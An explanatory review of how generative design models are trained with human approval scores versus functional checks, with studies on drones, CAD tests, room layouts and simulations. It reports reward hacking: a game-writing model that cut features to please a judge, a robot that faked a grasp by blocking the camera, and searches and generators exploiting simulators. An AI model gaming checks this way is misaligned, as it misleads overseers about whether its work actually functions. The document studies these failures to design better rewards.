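In the clearest before-and-after test outside CAD, training favored function and the appearance of the designs suffered. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B to write browser games, using a reward from an AI agent that played each game and a vision-language model that judged the result. The judge considered both behavior and appearance, but it tended to overlook a decline in appearance when the game worked better. Qwen learned to simplify its graphics and leave out features while keeping a few easily verified interactions.

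| Training | Looks | Function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Reward from playing the game | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With a penalty for looking worse than a reference | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| With extra credit for code that ran during successful actions | 87.5 | 63.2 |

This fits the earlier account of competing attributes, since it shows that a reward can improve function and damage appearance in the same generator. The result is not evidence that rewarding appearance damages function.

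Penalizing games that looked worse than a reference restored their appearance but cut the functional gain by about half, from 4.4 points to 2.1. The full method improved both scores beyond their original levels, so appearance and function could improve together. During these tests, the share of the agent's actions that succeeded rose from 48% with the original model to 67% with the final one. This gain may be somewhat inflated because the same judging system supplied the training reward, but the original figure suggests that more than half of the actions failed before training.

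One could test the causal claim more directly by training a generator on screenshots alone, then checking whether the controls it produces work. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, expected such training to neglect usability, so they trained their web page generators on three combined rewards: whether the code passed a basic check, how the page looked, and how many of an agent's interactions with it succeeded.

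## Can people judge by eye whether a design works?

A preference model learns from people's choices, so its errors may come from their mistakes. If people can spot a weak chair in a picture, better training data could help the model spot it too. Otherwise, a model that predicts their choices more accurately will only reproduce their mistakes more closely.

People notice some faults that scores miss. Hong and colleagues could tell clean images from distorted ones by eye, while HPS did little better than chance. But how well a design works is often harder to see than a distortion such as a bent racket.

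### Choosing a drone from its picture

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how well people could pick the best of several drones designed by a generative AI system. The 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students who took part each chose one drone for each of three jobs, such as carrying at least 10 kg of monitoring equipment over wildfires. They had 2 drones to choose from for one job, 8 for another and 16 for the third.

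For each job, participants chose once from renderings, once from performance figures with a chart, and once from both. The figures came from a simulator and included hover time, maximum lift, weight, speed and cost. The table shows how often each group chose the best drone, as defined by a formula.

| Drones to choose from | Group | Renderings | Figures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hobbyists | 14% | 93% | 59% |
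| 2 | Students | 10% | 98% | 66% |
| 8 | Hobbyists | 3% | 45% | 17% |
| 8 | Students | 1% | 47% | 34% |
| 16 | Hobbyists | 0% | 34% | 17% |
| 16 | Students | 1% | 43% | 27% |

Random guessing would have found the best drone 50%, 12.5% and 6% of the time, and people who saw only renderings did much worse. In the smallest problem, 89% chose the weaker of the two drones. They would have split about evenly if the renderings had been uninformative, so this is opposition rather than blindness, in the terms used earlier.

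The weaker drone had a conventional shape, with six propellers arranged symmetrically and level with the body. The better one had propellers at a different height from the body. It hovered for 429 seconds instead of 212, lifted 50 kg instead of 27 and cost $657 instead of $845. The same preference appeared in the largest problem, where 5 of the 16 drones were conventional. From renderings, 89% of people chose one of those five, compared with 11% from figures and 46% from both. (These three percentages include four aerospace professionals who took the same survey.)

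Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference model that accurately learned the choices people made from renderings would score the weaker drone of the first pair about 2.1 points higher than the better one. If a generator made the two drones equally often before training, training it to the KL optimum at β = 1 would make the weaker one about eight times as common as the better one. The people choosing also had relevant knowledge, and they picked the drone they thought was best for a job, not the one they found most attractive.

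However, the best drone had an unusual shape in all three problems, so a preference for conventional shapes always hurt participants' performance. The experiment doesn't measure how often good designs look odd. If most good drones looked conventional, the same preference would usually help.

### Adding a picture to the figures

The comparison between renderings and figures favored the figures, because they nearly revealed which drone was best. Xu and colleagues identified the best drone with a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, thrust, cost and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight. Participants saw hover time, cost, and maximum lift instead of thrust, and could calculate effective lift by subtraction.

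Comparing numbers alone with numbers and renderings together is more informative, because people had the same numbers both times and could have done equally well by ignoring the renderings. When the renderings were added, the students' accuracy fell by 32, 13 and 17 percentage points in the three problems. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the average change in a person's accuracy divided by the standard deviation of those changes) were 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30, compared with 2.31, 0.90 and 0.83 for numbers over renderings. The hobbyists' accuracy also fell in every problem, although the drop with 16 drones was not statistically significant.

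The renderings may have biased people toward familiar shapes, but they may also have revealed problems that the simulator left out. The wildfire job called for steady flight in crosswinds, which the formula did not score, and participants had instructions to consider factors the AI might not have simulated. One of the aerospace professionals recognized the best-scoring drone from its figures, but thought it had practical flaws and chose one that looked more reliable. Flying the drones would show whether people who chose this way were right.

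The formula's answer is also debatable when there are more drones to choose from. Among the 16 drones, the one it ranked highest cost $1,584, hovered for 238 seconds and lifted 241 kg. When the renderings appeared alongside the figures, the drone that gained the most support was a conventional one that cost $806, hovered for 194 seconds and lifted 154 kg. A buyer who cared more about price could reasonably prefer it. In the two-drone problem, one drone was better on all four measures, so the formula's weights made no difference. That problem also had the largest drop in accuracy, so it is the best evidence that renderings can mislead people who already have the relevant figures.

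The order of the three formats may have contributed to the drop in accuracy in the last one. Everyone appears to have seen renderings first, then figures, then both. Xu and colleagues changed the order of the problems for about half of the students and found no effect. Practice should have improved accuracy in the last format, but some people may have been tired or assumed that an extra picture meant they should change their answer. Showing each format to a different group would rule out these explanations.

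### Better pictures of the same design

Two earlier studies suggest that presentation has less influence on judgments of function. As Xu and colleagues summarize them, Reid, MacDonald and Du (2013) found that different visual representations of a product changed customers' preferences but not their judgments of its function, and Detchprohm and colleagues (2025) found that a picture's visual quality did not affect how functional people thought the product was.

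These findings are compatible with the drone results because the earlier studies changed how a design was drawn, while the drone participants compared designs with different shapes. A more polished drawing may do little to make a chair seem stronger, even if a more familiar shape does a lot. The earlier studies also measured how well people thought a design would work, so their judgments could have been wrong even if they stayed the same across drawing styles.

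This suggests that a generator trained for approval may not convince people that a design works just by improving the lighting. Better lighting could still win it votes, because people giving a preference vote aren't asked whether the design works.

### Attractive interfaces seem easier to use

Researchers studying computer interfaces have asked more directly whether people mistake beauty for function. For *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (1995), Kurosu and Kashimura had 26 people each arrange the same buttons and displays on a cash machine screen. Another 252 students rated pictures of the layouts for beauty and for how easy they looked to use. The two ratings correlated at 0.59.

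Kurosu and Kashimura also measured seven features that interface designers believed would make a layout easier to use, such as placing the cancel key far from the number keys. Most were only weakly correlated with how usable the layout looked (0.14 for the cancel key's distance and 0.08 for the number of key groups). The researchers concluded that beauty may strongly affect people even when they are trying to judge function.

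One of the seven features, a telephone-style arrangement of the number keys, was more closely related to apparent usability than beauty was. Layouts with this arrangement looked easier to use, with a coefficient of 0.73, although this is probably a different statistic designed for categories. Familiarity may therefore have mattered at least as much as beauty, much as it did with the drones. A familiar keypad may also be easier to use in practice, in which case people were responding to a useful clue.

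People in the study tended to expect the layouts they considered beautiful to be easy to use. Nobody used the 26 layouts, so the study could not show that attractive layouts misled anyone. *Aesthetics and apparent usability* (1997) describes three experiments in Israel that again found very high correlations between judgments of beauty and expected ease of use.

In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) asked 132 engineering students to rate nine of the layouts, then assigned each student one that they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. The students used it to do 11 tasks on a simulated cash machine, such as checking a balance or withdrawing money. For about half of them, the researchers made the machine worse by adding delays averaging nine seconds per task and buttons that didn't respond to the first press.

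Before using the machine, students assigned to a beautiful layout rated its usability at about 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for those assigned to an ugly one. Afterward, the layout's beauty still affected how usable they thought the machine was, but the delays and faulty buttons did not, even though the students had experienced those faults themselves.

The experiment doesn't fully separate beauty from expected usability. Students assigned to a beautiful layout had usually also rated it easy to use, so their later ratings may partly reflect a reluctance to change their minds. Assigning layouts without regard to the students' earlier ratings would have reduced this problem.

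A later experiment by Tuch, Roth and colleagues, *Is beautiful really usable?* (2012), found the opposite pattern. The researchers built four versions of an online shop, combining high or low beauty with high or low usability. Eighty people each searched one version for specific items and rated it before and after use. Beauty did not affect how usable they thought the shop was, but usability affected how beautiful they thought it was afterward.

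In the studies of cash machines, the designs people found more beautiful also seemed easier to use, but in the online shop, a bad experience made the design less attractive. These results don't support a general rule that beauty makes things seem to work better. People who rate pictures of chairs for a preference model never sit in them, so any fault they would discover by using the chair can't lower their ratings.

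### The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object

A 2017 robotics experiment shows how training on human judgments can reward failures that people can't see. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model based on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

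People approved of the false grasp because the video gave them too little information about depth, so a reward model could predict their preferences accurately and still reward the false grasp.

The drone experiment tested how people judged designs that already existed, while the robot's behavior developed during training. It is therefore a closer match to the claim that approval training can make failures more common, although it is a single example and involves movement, not design. (People can also misjudge the work of language models, as a later section discusses.)

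To address this, the researchers added visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A second camera angle might also have helped. A rendering of a room from above could reveal a blocked door that can't be seen from the doorway. But no camera angle would show how much weight a chair can hold.

### Showing people physical evidence

People need measurements or simulations to judge properties that a picture can't show, and the drone experiment is direct evidence that these can help. In the two-drone problem, adding performance figures to the renderings raised the share of participants who chose the better drone from 11% to 65%. A preference model trained on the choices made with the figures would favor the better drone by about 0.6 points, whereas one trained on the choices made from renderings alone would favor the weaker drone by 2.1.

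People did better still, at 97%, when they saw the figures without renderings. This suggests asking people about performance before showing them a picture, or asking one group about performance and another about looks. But when the figures contain everything that matters, a program can rank the designs without people. People are most useful when they notice something the figures leave out, and they may need the picture to do that.

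Some new design tools let users see a design's predicted physical behavior as well as its shape. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (De Campos, Drygala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. A user sets targets for lift and drag, and one neural network generates a shape. Another predicts the airflow around it and displays the result as an image. The prediction takes about 0.4 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about two minutes for a conventional simulation on a single processor core, so the user can see the airflow change while adjusting the design.

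The airfoil experiment tested how accurate the predictions were, not whether people chose better designs after seeing them. On more than 17,000 simulations held out from training, the average error was 4.8% for air speed in the main direction of flow and 26% for pressure. When the researchers calculated forces from the predicted airflow, the average error was 40% for lift and 121% for drag.

Relative errors can look very large when the true value is close to zero, which may explain some of the error in lift. The results still show how even physical evidence can mislead. De Campos and colleagues examine only one predicted airflow image closely. It reproduces the broad pattern well but has errors near the wing's surface and in the air behind it. Drag depends heavily on what happens at the surface, so a person shown a convincing picture of the airflow could still choose a wing with too much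 drag.

De Campos and colleagues recommend checking final designs with conventional simulation when the stakes are high. They also propose showing an estimate of the system's uncertainty beside each design, which would give users some warning before they trust the picture.

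## How can a program check that a design works?

A program can often calculate how wide a gap is or how much a leg bends, which people can't measure by looking at a picture. Automatic checks range from confirming that a file opens to simulating a heavy load, and passing an easy check is weak evidence that a design would pass a harder one.

### Five levels of checking

Suppose someone asks for a wooden table with four legs, and a language model writes a CAD program for it. A developer could check the result at five levels, listed from weakest to strongest. Each fault listed would pass the check in the row above.

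| Check | A fault it catches | Why the weaker check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | A misspelled command stops the program | There is no weaker check |
| The shape is a valid solid | The tabletop has no underside, so it encloses no volume | The program finishes without an error |
| The design meets the stated requirements | The legs stop 1 mm below the tabletop | The tabletop and each leg are valid solids on their own |
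| The design passes a simulation | The legs are so thin that they buckle under 50 kg | The request gave no thickness for the legs |
| A physical table passes a trial | The screws pull out when someone leans on the table | The simulation treats the tabletop and legs as one piece |

Some of these faults are very hard to see in a picture. If a 1,200 mm tabletop spans 1,000 pixels, a 1 mm gap is less than one pixel wide.

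Many generated designs fail simpler checks well before simulation. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on written briefs and pictures for 300 machine parts. Of the 2,400 resulting programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid. Only 432 of those, 18% of the total, also met the stated requirements, which covered dimensions, numbers of features and basic manufacturing limits such as a minimum wall thickness. The models had one attempt at each part and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the best current models would probably do better.

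Training can also perfect a model's results at one level of checking but not at the next. In *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada (2026) trained a model to turn engineering drawings into CAD programs, rewarding it for how closely each part overlapped a reference part. Every program the trained model wrote for four sets of 100 test drawings ran and produced a solid. But the average overlap, where 1 means an identical shape, ranged from 0.30 to 0.78 across the sets.

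### Tests written from the request

A table can be correct without matching a reference table, because a request seldom specifies every dimension. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each part against the request itself. Each CADTest is a short Python program that measures the finished solid to check one property, then returns a message explaining why the part passed or failed. A part must pass every test to pass overall.

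One of their requests is for a table with a leg at each corner. The tests check that the table is a single connected solid with only flat faces, that the bottoms of the legs are square and that the overall proportions are reasonable. But a test can be stricter than the request. One requires exactly 18 faces, which is correct if the legs are flush with the tabletop's edges. A table with its legs set slightly inward has 26 faces and would fail, although many people would accept it.

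Mallis and colleagues used two language models to write and improve the tests:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the request and a correct CAD program, then writes faulty versions of the program, called mutants. If the request is for a cylinder with a centered hole, a mutant might have the hole off center.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes tests from the request alone. It never sees the correct program, so the tests can't simply copy that program's choices.
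3. Software runs the tests on the correct part, on the mutants, and on copies of both in different positions and orientations.
4. Claude reads the results and revises the tests. The aim is for the correct part to pass every test and for each mutant to fail at least one.

After four rounds, the researchers discarded any tests that the correct part still failed. They applied the procedure to 200 parts, each with an abstract request and a detailed one, and kept 5,937 tests, or about 15 per request. The tests cover solid validity, numbers of faces and edges, types of surface, dimensions, volumes and spatial relationships, but not strength.

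The procedure comes from software engineering, where it is called mutation analysis. Its main measure is the mutation score, the share of mutants that fail at least one test. To check whether the improved tests worked only on familiar faults, the researchers also ran them on new mutants.

| Mutation score | Abstract requests | Detailed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants used to improve the tests, after improvement | 93% | 91% |
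| New mutants, before improvement | 55% | 64% |
| New mutants, after improvement | 73% | 79% |

The improvement carried over to new faults, but the tests still missed about a quarter of them. The miss rate could differ for real generated designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the tests and the new mutants, so it may have left the same kinds of fault out of both. Generators may also make mistakes that neither model covered.

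A miss rate of a quarter limits what training on the tests could achieve. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are correct and pass, while the tests catch 30 of the 40 faulty ones. Then 70 designs pass, and 10 of those, or about 14%, are faulty. Rewarding designs for passing would make passing designs more common, but outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions at the KL optimum. Training could therefore greatly reduce the share of faulty designs from 40%, but not below 14%, however strong the optimization.

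### Agreement with human judgment

Mallis and colleagues also compared their tests with human judgments. Five researchers with CAD experience opened 125 generated parts in CAD software and judged whether each one met every stated requirement. The majority accepted 98 parts and rejected 27.

The comparison uses ROC-AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen accepted part above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

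| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CADTests, as the share of requirements met | 0.848 |
| Vision-language judge | 0.680 |
| Geometric distance from a reference part | 0.674 |
| CLIP | 0.59 |

The vision-language judge uses the scoring method from CADFusion, the system described earlier that was trained on visual feedback. All four figures are rough because there were only 27 rejected parts. The judge and geometric distance are effectively tied, but chance is unlikely to explain the tests' large lead.

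The five researchers who judged the parts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also judged parts only against the request, so their agreement with the tests doesn't show that the tests predict whether a part would work in use.

As a measure of function, geometric distance penalizes acceptable designs for differing from the reference and can overlook small differences that matter. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes two bicycle frames that look almost the same, except that two pieces of one don't connect. Under the same load, one frame bends more than 100 times as far as the other. *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that two parts can overlap almost completely even when features that should share an axis don't line up.

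### Feedback from tests and from pictures

A model can also use the results of a check to correct its design. Mallis and colleagues first let models run their CAD programs and see any error messages. They then added either four rendered views of the part or tests that the model wrote itself, along with logs of measurements taken as the program built the part. The table shows the share of parts that passed every test in the benchmark.

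| Model and feedback | Detailed requests | Abstract requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, error messages | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with rendered views | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with tests and logs | 51.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, error messages | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tests and logs | 62.5% | 81.0% |

With 200 requests of each kind, half a percentage point is a single part, so the rendered views made almost no difference. Tests and logs helped Claude much more than GPT-5.2, especially on abstract requests. Part of Claude's gain may come from the benchmark itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the tests that graded the parts and may have interpreted ambiguous requests the same way both times. GPT-5.2's smaller gains, of seven parts and one part, don't have this problem.

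*ToolCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that received text messages from the CAD software with a version that received visual feedback. The visual version fell further behind as the parts became more complex. On designs with one component, the success rates were 87% with text and 86% with visual feedback. On designs with five or more, they were 30% and 16%. In two of the paper's examples, a vision-language judge approved designs with a missing component or a wrongly combined shape because the renderings looked almost right.

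Pictures can be more useful when they show more of the design. Son, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a set of 21 views of each design, including close-ups and x-ray views of the interior, in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026). The average share of engineering requirements that its designs met rose from 19% to 29%. Joglekar and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the drawing it received with drawings of the part it had made. After two rounds of comparison and some repairs to broken programs, the average overlap with the reference rose on all four test sets, in one case from 0.59 to 0.73. That task suits visual feedback unusually well because the request is a drawing.

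### What a simulation leaves out

Engineers often test a design's strength with finite element analysis. The software divides the part into many small pieces and calculates how they deform under a given load. The answer depends on which loads and kinds of failure the engineer includes.

That choice can change the result for the wooden table. Suppose each leg is 700 mm long and 10 mm square, and the table has to hold 50 kg. Each leg carries about 123 newtons over 100 square millimeters, a stress of about 1.2 megapascals (MPa). Many woods can withstand 30 MPa or more along the grain, so a simulation that calculated only stress would pass the table.

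But a slender leg bends sideways long before the wood crushes. The load at which it buckles is

buckling load = π² · E · I / (K · L)²

where E is the stiffness of the wood, about 10,000 newtons per square millimeter, and L is the leg's length. For a square leg, I is the width to the fourth power divided by 12. K reflects how freely the ends can move, and it equals 2 for a leg fixed firmly to a tabletop that can sway. The buckling load is then 42 newtons, about a third of what each leg has to carry, so the table would collapse. Legs 20 mm wide could each carry about 670 newtons, because doubling the width multiplies the buckling load by 16.

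The simulations in *CADEngBench* leave out buckling, as well as heat and contact between parts. They calculate stress and deformation for single parts under simple loads, then compare the results with those for a reference part:

difference = | log( generated part's value / reference part's value ) |

A part with half the reference's stress gets the same difference, 0.69, as a part with twice the stress. The test also sets engineering limits, but a part much stronger than the reference can still fail, so the test measures both whether the part is strong enough and whether it behaves like the reference.

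A part can fail a check even when its simulation finishes. Singh and colleagues attempted 1,809 simulations of generated parts, and about a third passed. In 573 cases, the software couldn't divide the part into pieces or find where to apply the loads. In another 554, the simulation finished but the part exceeded a limit or differed too much from the reference. The solver failed in only 5.

The researchers also repeated simulations after changing one of a part's dimensions, since engineers often adjust a design for a new use. In one generated part, changing the radius of the flange, a flat rim used to attach the part, also moved features that should have stayed in place. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa instead of 1.15 MPa. Testing the part only at its original size could have missed the mistake.

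Son and colleagues test designs against absolute limits instead of comparing them with a reference. Their 50 briefs include an off-road vehicle frame that must keep its stress below 247 MPa and withstand at least 1.5 times the expected rollover load without buckling. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at two effort settings, made 400 first attempts, none of which met every requirement. When GPT-5.5 could revise its designs up to nine times using visual feedback and simulation reports, its designs for 9 of the 50 briefs passed.

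Some of those nine designs became stronger. For example, a steel column that had been too slender passed after the model added bracing. Three others were structurally mostly adequate from the start, and the model only had to add labels or mass values that the checking program needed. A higher pass rate can therefore come partly from more complete data.

### When designs exploit the check

A check that misses some flaws does little harm if few designs have those flaws. Optimization can make such designs more common because it favors whatever scores well, just as a few overrated designs came to dominate in the earlier example of errors in an approval score.

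A check that only tests whether a mesh exists can pass a design that ignores the request. Zhai and colleagues use a similarly weak check, which counts a program as valid if it runs and produces a shape with any volume, so a plain cube passes whatever the request was. They warn that a model rewarded only for working code would drift toward such shapes, though they did not test this. To prevent it, they also rewarded overlap with a reference part and correct design relationships.

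A design search can exploit the simulator that scores its designs. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model proposed three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels for a flat roof, and a simulator scored each one by the energy it would collect on a summer day. The first search found designs that seemed about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in midair.

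The researchers responded with a check that starts from the panels on the ground and follows shared corners to find every connected panel. The next search produced tiny slivers and overlapping panels, and the simulator did not detect that they blocked one another's light. After the researchers fixed that too, the search found a design that collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. The repaired check still counts a panel as attached if it touches its neighbor at only one corner.

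A model can also learn to exploit a calculated reward during training, much as Brenner and colleagues' search for individual designs did. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a model trained to propose new crystals, with a reward based partly on their calculated stability. When no rule discouraged single-element crystals, they accounted for almost all the growth in apparent discoveries. The standard evaluation methods of two other projects also accepted these crystals, so a second score could have missed the problem. After the researchers added a penalty for single-element crystals, they made up only 0.4% of the successful results.

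Visual checks of three-dimensional objects can have similar gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes generators that learned from scores for flat views and made objects with several front faces. Each view can look convincing even though the whole object is wrong.

Developers can block some shortcuts in advance. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes a model that designs machines in a simulated world, including some that throw a boulder. The reward depends on how far and how high the boulder goes, so the researchers added penalties for machines that roll or carry it instead of throwing it. But predicting every shortcut is hard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players kept finding new bugs in the physics software after its developers fixed an earlier one.

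### Trying the real object

A simulation without obvious bugs can still differ from the physical world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a language model that used only simulation results to write the reward for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The real robot did not walk at all (its forward speed was 0.0 meters per second). The training had not included random changes to the simulated conditions, which can prepare a robot for differences between simulation and reality.

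A physical trial of the wooden table could reveal that the screws pull out, which a simulation without screws can't show. But the trial would test only that table under the loads someone applied, and it could miss a joint that would loosen after a year of daily use.

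## How can training reward both function and appearance?

Developers can build functional checks into training in several ways, and their choice determines how much function a generator can give up for a more attractive design. They can reward a weighted sum of function and approval scores. They can use a feasibility gate, which rewards appearance only if a design passes its functional checks. Or they can remove infeasible designs beforehand and search only among the rest.

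### Sums, gates and restricted search

Suppose a program scores two chairs for function and a preference model scores them for looks, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Function | Looks | Sum with equal weights | Gate at 0.8 for function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | Passes |
| Design B | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | Fails |

Suppose design A scores 1.0 for function and 0.4 for looks, while design B scores 0.5 for function and 0.95 for looks. If the reward adds the two scores with equal weights, B wins by 1.45 to 1.40, although it works half as well. A would win if function counted more than 1.1 times as much as looks, but other pairs of designs would need other weights. For example, if function counted 1.2 times as much, A would still lose, by 1.60 to 1.64, to a chair that scores 0.7 for function and 0.8 for looks. Multiplying the two scores also favors B, by 0.475 to 0.40.

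With the gate, A wins regardless of the weights, because B fails and gets no credit for its looks. Restricting the search has the same effect if it excludes B before anyone judges its appearance.

Engineers often combine goals into one score by adding rewards and subtracting penalties. For example, *A Reward-Directed Diffusion Framework for Generative Design Optimization* (2025) rewards wing sections for high lift relative to drag and ship hulls for low resistance, then subtracts a penalty for breaking feasibility rules. An infeasible design can still outscore a feasible one if its extra reward exceeds the penalty.

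In the earlier KL-penalty example, 10% of the original generator's designs were unworkable but scored half a point higher than the rest. The table shows the share of unworkable designs at the optimum in that example under each of these choices.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval score alone | 15% | 94% |
| Approval score, minus 1 for failing the check | 6% | 0.07% |
| Approval score alone, after screening leaves 1% unworkable | 1.6% | 60% |

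With the penalty, stronger training makes failures rarer instead of more common. This works because the 1-point penalty is larger than the half point that unworkable designs gain from their looks. With a gate, developers don't have to guess how large that gain could become.

Screening gives the generator a better starting point but doesn't change the incentive, so strong training can make the few remaining bad designs more common. If screening removed every unworkable design, none would return at the optimum, because training with a KL penalty only changes how common each design is among those the screened generator could already produce.

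Gates have a different weakness. A chair that scores 0.8 for function and 0.95 for looks passes the gate and beats design A, which may be what the developer wants. But if looks and function conflict, training will tend to produce designs that score just above the threshold. Small errors in the function check matter most for these designs, so the threshold needs a safety margin.

### A gate for room layouts

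Yang and colleagues built their room-layout system, Design-MLLM, around a gate. It was their response to the finding that about 40% of layouts from existing models broke rules on the space a human body needs. A program checks each layout for three kinds of fault:

- **Collisions.** For each pair of objects, the program divides the volume they share by the total volume they occupy. It does the same for furniture and walls.
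- **Clearance.** Main routes need a gap of about 0.9 meters, so a gap of 0.7 meters adds 0.2 to the penalty.
- **Adjacency.** Some objects belong together, such as a nightstand and a bed. Each missing connection adds 1.

The feasibility score is the negative of the weighted total. A separate score for looks combines three measures: how well a view from above matches the requested style, according to CLIP; how evenly the furniture balances around the room's center; and how well the colors suit the requested atmosphere. The combined score is

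feasibility + looks, if feasibility reaches the threshold

feasibility − a large penalty, otherwise

after the program rescales feasibility and looks to a common range.

The system learns by group-relative training, so the gate has the useful side effect of limiting the influence of looks until failures become rare. Suppose three of four rooms pass and score 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, while the fourth fails and scores −8.5. Their advantages are about 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and −1.73, so training favors the three passing rooms almost equally. Without the fourth room, the advantages would have been −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

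Yang and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests. In the table, overlap measures how badly objects collide, and a lower pathway cost means people can reach the furniture more easily.

| System | Overlap | Style match | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutGPT | 12.65% | 22.4 | 4.42 |
| Holodeck | 4.17% | 24.1 | 2.38 |
| I-Design | 1.16% | 25.8 | 0.85 |
| FlairGPT | 0.54% | 26.2 | 1.02 |
| Design-MLLM | 0.58% | 31.5 | 0.79 |

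Design-MLLM matched FlairGPT, which uses a language model and a constraint solver, on overlap and beat it on style. But style was scored with the same kind of CLIP comparison used to train Design-MLLM, so part of its lead shows only that the training worked. In a more independent test, 25 people preferred Design-MLLM to FlairGPT in 68% of comparisons on stylized requests.

The results don't show how far the 40% figure fell, because the researchers did not report the same measure for the trained system.

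### What the gate itself contributed

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of the system without one of its two scores.

| Version | Overlap | Style match |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.58% | 31.5 |
| Without the feasibility score | 10.20% | 27.2 |
| Without the score for looks | 8.50% | 25.1 |

Rewarding feasibility clearly helped, since overlap was much higher without it. However, removing the feasibility score also removes the gate, the rule that withholds credit for looks, so the comparison can't show whether the gate worked better than simply adding the two scores. Testing that would require keeping both scores and removing only the gate.

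The last row is puzzling because a system trained only on feasibility should rarely produce colliding furniture, yet its overlap was nearly 15 times that of the full system. The paper describes these layouts as physically valid, which is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 8.5%. Training may have varied a lot from run to run, or the two versions may have differed in some other way.

In another test, overlap rose sharply when the weight on looks, usually 0.5, was raised above 0.8. Yang and colleagues explain that the gain in looks then outweighed the penalty for collisions. A strict gate would prevent this, because a colliding layout would get no credit for looks. The threshold probably tolerates small overlaps, so layouts within that tolerance are scored by an ordinary weighted sum, in which better looks can still offset collisions.

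### When almost every design fails

A gate that gives every failing design the same score provides no training signal when all the designs in a group fail. If 1% of a generator's designs are feasible, all the designs in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time. Design-MLLM avoids this problem by using a graded feasibility score, so when all the rooms in a group fail, the one with the smallest violations still gets a positive advantage.

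Other systems also give different scores to different failures. *PhyScene3D* (2026), which arranges objects on tabletops, gives −100 for output in the wrong format, a penalty of up to 50 for collisions, and +50 for a scene with none. *GeoCycler* (2026), which designs ring-shaped protein fragments, gives a reward of 1 when the ring closes and at most 0.1 when it nearly does.

Partial credit can also backfire. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a language model to write programs that solve optimization problems. Its usual reward gave no credit to any solution that broke a constraint. Switching to a graded penalty, which gave some credit to slightly infeasible solutions with high scores, lowered the average pass rate over three runs to 57.4%. The graded penalty let other merits make up for a violation, whereas in *GeoCycler* a failing design earns more only by coming closer to feasibility.

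Goals that allow compromise can still be added together after a pass-or-fail check. *MatMind* (2026) first checks that a proposed material is valid, then adds scores for stability, novelty and diversity. A material that scores zero on one of these can still earn reward from the others, which gives the model a signal to learn from.

### A simulator as the judge

*DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a physics simulator to train a generator to turn a picture into a 3D object that stands up by itself. Given pictures of stable objects from its own training data, the generator TRELLIS made objects that fell over about 30% of the time. For another generator, Hunyuan3D 2.0, the figure was about 15%.

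Simulating every output during training would have been too slow, so the researchers collected the results in advance. They used TRELLIS to make 312,000 objects from pictures of people, animals and everyday things, then placed each one upright on flat ground in the simulator. An object counted as stable if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees.

They then trained TRELLIS on these labels, either with DPO, using pairs of stable and unstable objects, or with a new method called direct reward optimization (DRO). DRO uses the usual denoising error, with a sign that depends on the label:

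loss = w(t) · s · ‖noise − predicted noise‖²

Here w(t) weights each noise level, and s is +1 for a stable object and −1 for an unstable one. Training makes the network better at reconstructing stable objects and worse at reconstructing unstable ones. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't need paired examples.

The table shows results on 780 pictures of 65 objects that the researchers had left out of the training set. The last column measures distance from the true shape, so lower is better.

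| Training | Stable | Average tilt | Distance from true shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.1° | 0.0485 |
| Ordinary training on stable objects only | 89.5% | 10.2° | 0.0440 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 0.0480 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 0.0440 |

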